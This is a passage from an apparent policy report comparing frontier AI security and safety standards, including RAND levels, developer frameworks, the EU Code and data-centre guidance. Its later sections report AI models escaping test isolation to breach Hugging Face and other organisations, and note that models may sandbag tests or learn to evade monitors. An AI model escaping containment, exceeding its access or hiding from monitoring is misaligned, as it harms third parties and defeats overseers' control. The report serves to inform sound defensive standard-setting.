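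Anthropic loosened its commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It had previously committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company keeps its ASL-3 protections, adds protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and still lists its recommendations for the industry separately.

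Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels more directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside assessment from December 2025, quotes DeepMind's policy as assigning SL2 to models that pass the first threshold for helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It says it is adopting RAND's goals and principles, but not RAND's lists of measures.

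SL2 seems low for these dangers. DeepMind writes that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks might interest "well-resourced state actors", yet RAND designed SL2 to stop opportunistic professionals and puts states two levels higher. At one point, DeepMind cites harm to innovation as a reason against a higher level. That harm is real, but it means DeepMind does not set its levels by the expected attacker alone.

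The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires security controls for a model that OpenAI rates "High" on a dangerous capability. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework does not specify a RAND level, so outsiders have to infer which attackers the controls should stop.

Outside observers are mostly unimpressed by DeepMind's plans. The newsletter ailabwatch found no details that would make them credible and no way to hold the company to them, and noted that DeepMind presents its levels as recommendations. The assessment from December 2025 was more favorable about DeepMind's explanations of its choices, but it called the phrase "generally aligned with" RAND's levels vague.

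*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, estimates that frontier developers are at roughly SL3. It also cites a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover weaknesses at suppliers too. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* judges that current best practice falls short of SL5 and probably still will when AI research becomes largely automated. These are informed opinions, and no developer appears to have published an independent audit against RAND's levels.

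### Objections and replies

Critics argue that the upper levels cost too much. A developer would need special buildings, chips that do not fully exist yet and a far larger security team. A rival that skipped these measures could spend the money on training instead. Supporters reply that only the most dangerous models need SL4 or SL5, and that the task force is asking developers to prepare for SL5, not to adopt it now. But even preparing means paying for buildings and chip features that a company may never use. Rivals that don't take the same measures could also still spend more on training, which is why Anthropic and DeepMind both present SL4 as a task for the whole industry.

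A related complaint is that tight security slows research. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND replies that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because most researchers need to use a model and very few need to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues similarly let staff and AI agents try out untested code in confined environments outside the enclaves. This should satisfy people who mainly query the model, but it does much less for those who train models or study their internals.

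RAND thought that a private company probably could not reach SL5 without help from the national security community. Companies cannot run government background checks, for example, and the NSA's strongest network encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors.

Supporters mostly accept this and ask the government to help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme on hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that American companies could reach SL5 if it became necessary. Nevo wrote the proposal and is also listed first on RAND's 2024 study. The programme would suit a developer that trusts its government, but RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services act against organisations at home. Developers outside the United States may also find it difficult to adopt a standard that depends on American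 agencies.

Finally, some developers publish their weights. If anyone can download a model about as capable as the one in the enclave, the enclave protects very little. RAND agrees that guarding copies of a public model is pointless, and it applies its levels only to models whose weights are critical to secure. Supporters add that even a one-year lead gives defenders time to prepare for what the next public models will be able to do. The value of that time depends on how quickly open models catch up and on whether the secret model has dangerous capabilities that public ones lack, which developers can only find out by testing the models.

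## The case for frontier standards that cover what a model can do

Even if a developer prevents all theft of its model's weights, it could still sell access to someone who uses the model to build a weapon. The model might also do something dangerous that nobody asked for. Supporters of capability-based standards therefore conclude that a standard for frontier AI has to cover more than security. They say it should require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards that match the results, and withhold the model if the safeguards aren't good enough.

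Supporters of these standards can point to an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that other frontier developers' models have also escaped their test environments. Because the model itself carried out the breach, an audit of how well OpenAI protected its weights from theft would have missed the danger. Stronger isolation might have contained the model, but a developer has to test what a model can do to know that it needs such isolation.

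### How a frontier safety framework works

Many frontier developers already describe such tests and safeguards in their frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that these frameworks differ from traditional risk management because they must also address abilities that no model has yet.

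The frameworks vary, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Describe a threat. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model breaks into a company's network from start to finish without human help, even though the company has installed every patch and uses multifactor authentication.
2. Set a capability threshold. Google DeepMind works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause the harm. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
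3. Test the model. Testers need to find the most the model can do, so they may give it tools, fine-tune it or use a version without the usual refusals. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. METR found a commitment to this kind of testing in seven of the 12 frameworks.
4. Choose safeguards. Some protect the weights. Others limit what users can get from the model, for example by filtering its answers or restricting sensitive abilities to vetted customers.
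5. Decide what to do. The developer goes ahead, waits or stops. Nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model rated High for cyberattack capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

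On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out the company's response, which included more secure research environments and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning.

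OpenAI kept testing and decided on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not permanently ban release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. It also holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

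This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, especially as OpenAI began to act before it was certain. It is weaker evidence that frameworks prevent accidents, because OpenAI's was already in force when the other model breached Hugging Face. Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, so a standard also needs to cover how developers contain the models they test. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it, and by mid-August it was rewriting the framework.

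### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has a common text for this process, so that developers don't each have to invent their own. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

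The chapter applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from abilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model. Only a few developers have such models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act binds these developers whether or not they sign the Code, but signing gives them a simpler way to show compliance. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

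The table compares the ten commitments with NIST's SSDF.

| Commitment | What the developer promises | Counterpart in the SSDF |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, follow and update a safety and security framework | Security policies only |
| 2. Identify risks | Look for ways the model could cause large-scale harm | Threat modelling, but only of attacks on the software |
| 3. Analyse risks | Test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release | Testing and monitoring for vulnerabilities only |
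| 4. Accept or reject risks | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Criteria for security checks only |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Add safeguards against misuse and unwanted behaviour | None |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised access | Substantial overlap |
| 7. Model reports | Justify the decision to release to the EU's AI Office | None |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for managing risk | Security roles and training |
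| 9. Serious incidents | Track incidents and report them to the authorities | Response to vulnerabilities, but no reporting of harm to authorities |
| 10. Records and transparency | Keep detailed records and publish summaries where necessary | Records of releases and their components |

The SSDF overlaps with the Code mainly on security. It has no tests for dangerous abilities, no safeguards against a legitimate customer who misuses the model, and no rule for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

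Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every developer covered by the chapter has to assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much more harmful.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated attacks, such as on critical infrastructure.
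- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of these, the developer defines tiers of risk based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that the developer has a next threshold to watch for. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict, withhold or withdraw it as necessary. But each developer sets its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, so two signatories could follow the Code and release models that are not equally safe.

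The Code is more demanding about how developers test. Testers have to be at least as good at bringing out a dangerous ability as the people likely to misuse it. They should have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier model that passed the full process or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The report to the AI Office has to include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did.

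The developer must set a Security Goal that specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, among them a model that tries to copy itself, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such groups are close to the attacker RAND had in mind for SL3. The developer must also add any other attackers it expects. For a frontier model, these could well include a foreign state, but the Code does not explicitly require protection against states.

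The Code's security measures are much more specific than those in ETSI's baseline. They include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff who could access the weights, and isolation to stop a model from escaping. The Code also suggests limiting the rate of output, as the SL5 standard does. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may also skip the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

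The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must send an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days if the model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Some developers now have one document for the law and another for their own policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

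### What frameworks and older standards can learn from each other

International standards for managing risk are much older than the companies' frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares several of these standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The standards include ISO 31000 on risk management in general, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI, and ISO 14971 on medical devices.

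Frontier AI frameworks and ISO standards set out the same broad process. The company assigns responsibility, analyses its risks, compares them with a limit, reduces those that are too high and updates its approach over time. Much of the remaining difference is in vocabulary. For example, a "capability threshold" in a framework plays the role of a "risk criterion" in an ISO standard.

The frameworks are weakest at connecting a test result to an amount of risk. A framework might describe a model that can help a novice make a known weapon, without estimating how often this would lead to an attack or how many people would die. Aviation standards, by contrast, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether the tiers are comparable across risks, so a model rated Critical for cyberattacks may be more or less dangerous than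 one rated Critical for biology.

The frameworks also tend to start from a fixed list of risks and include little about how the company would discover new ones. Most don't define risk explicitly, rarely justify their thresholds, and don't make clear whether the people responsible have enough staff and money.

By contrast, the standards are systematic but abstract, and their writers mostly had products with a known purpose in mind. The maker of an insulin pump knows what it is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything customers will do with it. Ziosi and colleagues found that the standards rarely include outside testing and lack several safeguards that frontier developers use, such as releasing a model in stages. The general standards also don't explicitly cover incident reporting.

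Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two in a future standard that would keep the frameworks' thresholds and tests but require developers to justify each threshold and connect it to the likelihood and severity of harm. This is sensible but difficult to do well, because nobody has data on attacks carried out with an AI model's help that compares to the decades of accident data aviation regulators have. Without it, a developer that had to supply a number might just make a confident guess.

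In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention of the practice) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four areas, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores.

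Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The table shows the results by area. The last column is the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision from any framework on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
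|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column is probably the most useful because it shows that a typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can also borrow from other industries. For example, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

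The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, and a company could score well by making detailed promises that it then broke. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its tests), despite a commitment to share its results. The criteria also mostly reward a company for having a threshold, even if it is too high to be useful. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was scored. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

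SaferAI and the Oxford memo found many of the same weaknesses. For instance, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost all scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. But the two studies are not fully independent, because SaferAI staff worked on both.

### Formal standards in preparation

In the United States, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), one of two standards bodies that have started work in this area, is developing project 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI, which accredits INCITS, announced the project on 16 June in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The framework is for the most advanced general-purpose systems. It is supposed to cover the whole process of managing the distinct risks these systems may pose to public safety and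 security, such as advanced cyber and biological threats.

ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. Its announcement quotes Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, and lists him as moderator of a July session on the subject with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. INCITS does not appear to have published a draft yet, so it is too early to know whether the standard will contain requirements or only guidance, or whether it will cover loss of control, which the announcement does not mention.

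The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. A preliminary item lets experts explore a subject before they formally propose a standard, so it may never become one. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) described the item as new in May and named Gealy, of SaferAI, as its editor. There seems to be no public draft of this item either.

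Gealy also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, the draft standard for testing generative AI. He is second author of the Oxford memo, so its recommendations may well influence the SC 42 item.

### Immature tests and interested authors

Critics argue that capability tests are too immature to standardise. Testers may miss an ability because they used the wrong tools, and a model may deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested. Cohere left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework partly because it considers research on them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". SaferAI's results partly support this argument, because even the best provisions combined scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks. A committee that fixed a test and a passing score today could give the industry a false sense of security for years.

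Supporters reply that a standard can set the testing method without prescribing the particular test. The EU Code, for example, requires developers to match the skill of likely attackers and test the model under realistic conditions, but lets them choose the tasks. Even when the tests are poor, developers also have to decide whether to release their models, and ignoring an uncertain result would not make that decision safer. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra shows that "we cannot rule it out" can be enough to trigger safeguards. This reply answers the objection fairly well for testing methods but less well for thresholds, because nobody yet has a good way to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

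The other objection is that developers have too much influence over the text, because they write their own frameworks and can weaken them. For example, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version left them out, and Grok 4 had by then exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of OpenAI's 2025 revision, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. Several companies also measure risk relative to competitors' models, so standards could slip across the industry without any one company seeming reckless.

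The EU Code has a version of this problem. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best methods, so the standard would depend on how cautious the industry is. In many places, though, they require the "state of the art", which they define as going beyond best practice. The Commission also appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, as the chairs note in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text.

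Supporters add that a standard written without developers would probably be worse, because developers have the most experience testing frontier models and can tell a committee which safeguards work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the Code with what leading companies were already doing or promising voluntarily. Such comparisons help outsiders judge claims that a measure is impractical, since another company may already have adopted it.

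Developers don't control all the formal work either. The editor of the SC 42 item comes from the organisation that gave developers' frameworks a median score of 18%. Critics can also take part in the INCITS project, but a small non-profit may struggle to send even one person to every meeting, when a large developer can afford to send several engineers.

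## Do general security standards cover frontier AI development?

Supporters of extending general security standards expect nearly every control in a catalogue such as NIST's SP 800-53 to apply to a frontier developer. Some controls would need a stronger setting or a note that "sensitive data" includes checkpoints, and an overlay can supply both. Critics expect other controls to depend on something a frontier developer doesn't have, such as a point where it can inspect network traffic or a way to fix a known flaw. Tightening those controls would achieve little, so somebody would have to invent replacements.

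Where a control only needs tightening, frontier AI differs from ordinary software in degree. Where the control's assumption is false, it differs in kind.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) leans towards the critics. It draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, and describes frontier systems as a source of threats that "legacy cybersecurity practices alone cannot fully address". Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the paper's recommendations.

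A rough count supports extending general security standards to cover AI. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares SP 800-53 with the 243 clauses in the Cloud Security Alliance's list of AI controls. It rates 198 of the clauses as fully or substantially covered, with average coverage of 74.4%. But the mapping is unofficial and depends on its compilers' judgement, and some of the clauses would suit any company, such as having a policy on audits. The average also doesn't show how much the uncovered quarter matters to a frontier developer.

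### Six gaps in a training data centre

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, tests this more directly. It surveys widely used standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls, and looks for places where their assumptions fail in a single-owner, single-tenant data centre that trains frontier models. This case leaves out shared clouds and the servers that handle customer requests, so if anything it is an easier test for the standards.

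One gap concerns traffic inside the network. General standards mostly assume that dangerous traffic crosses the network's edge, where a firewall can inspect it, but most traffic in a training cluster never reaches the edge. Each accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations) uses its share of the data to work out how the weights should change, then combines its result with those of the other chips. The chips do this by writing directly to one another's memory, which largely bypasses the operating systems where security software normally runs. WWT's *Why network forensics needs a new architecture*, a supplier's blog post, puts the speed of these links at 400 gigabits to 1.6 terabits a second. Pausing the traffic to inspect all of it would keep thousands of chips waiting.

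An intruder inside the cluster could therefore move between machines or tamper with the training without passing an inspection point. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would cross the fastest of these links in ten seconds. But to steal it, the intruder would still have to get it out of the building, and a firewall or a limit on outgoing data can work at that point, so the gap is more serious for sabotage than for theft.

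Another gap is in the management network, which administrators use to run the cluster. Each server has a small extra processor, called a baseboard management controller, that works even when the operating system is off. It can restart the machine or replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. This lets a few people manage thousands of servers, but an intruder who reaches the network may gain the same control over all of them. The foundation recommends isolating this network and giving it the highest level of protection.

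Accelerators, network cards and switches all run their own firmware, so a frontier AI developer has to trust a lot of code that it did not write and often can't read. A developer that needs 100,000 of the best AI chips has few sellers to choose from, so it has less power to demand security changes than a bank that can switch to another server maker.

Checkpoints are hard to secure because each one is both a backup and a portable copy of the model. The usual advice is to keep backups in several places so that one fire or failed disk can't destroy them all, but every extra copy of a checkpoint gives a thief another target, and the thief needs only one. A run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 60 days produces 1,440, though the developer will probably delete most. An intruder could also alter a checkpoint and wait for the next hardware failure, after which training would resume from the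 altered weights. The foundation thinks existing standards don't cover this well enough. SP 800-218A, NIST's AI profile, partly fills the gap by telling developers to protect weights.

The foundation also found a gap in detection and response. Monitoring tools that work on an office network may not keep up with a cluster, and stopping a training run is expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 each per hour, pausing the run for a two-day investigation wastes $9.6 million of computing time. To avoid that loss, a manager may let the run continue while the team investigates an odd alert, which gives any intruder two more days.

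The last gap is physical security. A foreign intelligence service might attack a data centre's power and cooling systems or pick up its computers' electromagnetic signals. Outside classified facilities, data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against either.

Despite these gaps, the Foundation for American Innovation considers many of the existing standards' controls directly applicable and still foundational for ordinary data centres, and it does not call the standards wrong or insufficient. It recommends an overlay that starts from SP 800-53's high-impact baseline, which is stricter than the moderate baseline NIST assumed in its outline for predictive AI. It also recommends a common vocabulary for events such as checkpoint tampering. Without such a standard, developers either treat their clusters like any other data centre or improvise their own controls.

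These findings mostly fit what supporters of extension predict. For management networks, suppliers, checkpoints and buildings, the developer needs stronger or better-targeted versions of familiar controls. Traffic inspection and monitoring are harder because they need new tools to collect data and enforce rules inside accelerator networks, and an overlay can't require those tools until someone builds them.

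### What a comparison with supercomputers adds

Some of these gaps may be due more to the size of the clusters than to AI. Supercomputers for scientific simulations also connect thousands of processors over fast internal networks, and NIST had already written a security overlay for them. The draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centers with these supercomputers. Gaps that appear only in AI data centers are more likely to be new.

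Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into the same four zones as a supercomputer:

- Computing zone: Accelerators train models and run them for users.
- Data storage zone: Several layers of storage hold datasets, checkpoints and finished models, and often draw in data from outside.
- Access zone: Users and administrators enter here. In an AI data centre, this zone also has a gateway that receives requests, filters them and sends them to the right servers.
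- Management zone: Administrators configure and monitor everything else.

The access zone changes the most. A scientific supercomputer usually serves researchers with accounts, while an AI gateway may take requests from anyone. This exposes the model to extraction, prompt injection, and inputs that need enough computation to slow the service for everyone. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to log requests together with the answers to help spot suspicious activity.

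Shared data centres face a three-way "Trust Dilemma": customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from its tenants. Training one model across several sites also exposes internal traffic on long-distance links. The draft SL5 standard avoids this by banning direct network links between weight enclaves.

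Other threats come from the hardware. Accelerators may keep traces of one tenant's data in memory when the next tenant starts using them. Defective chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, which can damage a model even without an attack. Hardware can fail daily or even hourly, so developers save more checkpoints, which also need protection.

Guo and Tomlinson's recommendations are more conventional than their list of threats:

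- protect and monitor the gateway;
- log and check access to data and models throughout the data centre;
- adopt "zero trust", in which every user, device and program has to prove its identity continually, and use chips that keep data encrypted during processing;
- require human approval for critical steps, such as putting a model into production;
- design training so that it can survive hardware failures;
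- build in security and ways to verify it from the start.

All of these recommendations have counterparts in ordinary security and engineering, which helps the case for extending general standards to frontier AI. But the recommendations are very broad. The draft doesn't explain, for example, how an operator could tell a customer who is copying a model from one who just uses it a lot. Guo and Tomlinson present them as a foundation for later guidelines, not a comprehensive list.

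The draft's measures also leave out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel, all of which a related project is supposed to cover. The draft describes supply-chain attacks and dishonest employees as threats, but its measures would do little to prevent a spy from being hired. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the measures focus more on data-centre operators than on tenants or model owners. A frontier developer that rents its cluster would therefore need to agree with the operator on who implements which measures.

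In late August, NIST listed only Guo and Tomlinson's July draft. Comments closed on 25 September, and no later version seems to have appeared. NIST also held a workshop on the subject in July, as part of a wider effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* goes further and calls for a dedicated standard, which NIST would write with defence and security agencies. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build their guidelines on the supercomputer overlay, so the proposals for a dedicated standard and for an overlay could produce much the same document.

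Existing technology can provide strong protection if the operator accepts enough restrictions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that proven technologies are enough to build secure data centers today for running finished models. These data centers would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such restrictions might suit an intelligence agency, but they would be very hard for a team that is still training a model and changes its software every day.

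### When the intruder is the developer's own model

The data-centre analyses mostly address human attackers. But the attackers in the Hugging Face breach were OpenAI's own models, which had got around the controls isolating them from the internet during internal tests. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the breach lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026 and that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. OpenAI said the models' actions were unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the tests.

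Anthropic found three other incidents during testing in which its Claude models reached the public internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. OpenAI disclosed further cases in test environments run by other companies. The TechRadar article, by a manager at the security company Forescout, explains that in some cases the models exploited vulnerabilities in their isolation, while in others configuration errors had left a route to the internet open even though the models' instructions described a simulation.

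The cases caused by configuration errors look more like a failure to follow existing advice than a gap in the standards. Ordinary isolation controls would probably have prevented them. SP 800-53's moderate baseline includes a control for blocking all network traffic except what the organisation explicitly allows. If the testers had applied it and checked that it worked, the open route should have been closed.

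The cases involving vulnerabilities are harder, because a team can set up isolation correctly and still fail if the isolation software has an unknown flaw. General standards address this danger to some extent. For example, SP 800-53 has a control for "detonation chambers", isolated environments in which security staff open suspicious files. An analyst can usually isolate malware completely, but an agent under test needs tools and sometimes an outside connection, and it may try one route after another until it gets past whatever blocks its task. The same isolation methods apply, but they have to be much stronger, and the team has to assume that the agent will look for a way out.

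Few standards assume that a model might act against its developer. The insider provisions in the SSDF and ISO/IEC 27001 are mainly about people, and EN 304 223 has no provision for such a model. The EU's Code of Practice does require developers to guard against insiders that include a model trying to copy itself. Guo and Tomlinson also describe autonomous agents as "insiders", but make no recommendations specifically for them.

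In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published guidance on adopting AI agents. TinyFish quotes its advice to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritise containing risk over efficiency. TechInformed notes that the guidance fits agents into zero-trust security rather than creating a separate layer of AI controls. This also supports extending general security standards to AI, although the guidance is for organisations that adopt agents, not for developers training new ones.

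The fullest treatment so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. CyberScoop described it as the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments for AI models, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

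The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident is defined by its source, the AI system. The Hugging Face breach was both, but an agent could also cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it through prompt injection or a planted backdoor, so the poisoned coding assistant from the earlier example would be a cybersecurity problem, not a control incident.

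The first practice relies largely on existing guidance. Nine of its ten technical measures cite such guidance, including least privilege and strict limits on network access. The exception is to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task, which would be weak protection by itself. A TechRadar article argues that instructions cannot make up for weak infrastructure.

Some of the later practices have no obvious precedent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that developers should keep monitoring systems and logs out of the agent's reach, and treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. It also reports that they should have people verify key facts about an incident and cross-check those facts with models from a different family.

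The most unusual advice is to recover from an incident without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making that behaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model during training every time a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model might learn to follow the rule, or it might learn to avoid being caught. Ordinary incident plans don't have to consider this, because repairing a server doesn't train it to evade monitoring.

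NIST now plans to update its general guide to incident response. A NIST report quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* warns that conventional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* gives examples from the workshop behind the report. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the model behaves differently the next time. In a workshop abstract that NIST (2026) published, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services called the four phases of the old incident-response framework proven but wrote that each "requires rethinking" when the target is a model or an agent.

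### Differences of kind and of degree

The table compares general standards, such as the SSDF and SP 800-53, with AI-specific documents, including SP 800-218A, EN 304 223, the draft SL5 standard and the October practices. No AI-specific document covers everything in the AI-specific column.

| | General standards | AI-specific standards | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Code, data, accounts and equipment | Also weights, checkpoints, training data and system prompts | Degree |
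| Attackers | Criminals, spies and dishonest staff | Also customers who copy a model through its answers and, in a few documents, the model itself | Degree for customers, kind for the model |
| What counts as a flaw | A weakness in design, code or configuration that an attacker can exploit | Also harmful behaviour that the model learned in training | Kind |
| Whether a developer can patch it | Usually, with an update | Often only by retraining the model or adding safeguards around it, without certainty that the problem is gone | Kind |
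| Testing | Code review, scans and simulated break-ins | Also searches for poisoned data and attempts to make the model misbehave | Partly kind |
| Supply chain | Software, hardware and service providers | Also sellers of datasets and developers of pre-trained models | Degree |
| End of life | Erase data, destroy storage devices and cancel access | Also delete weights, checkpoints and training data | Degree |

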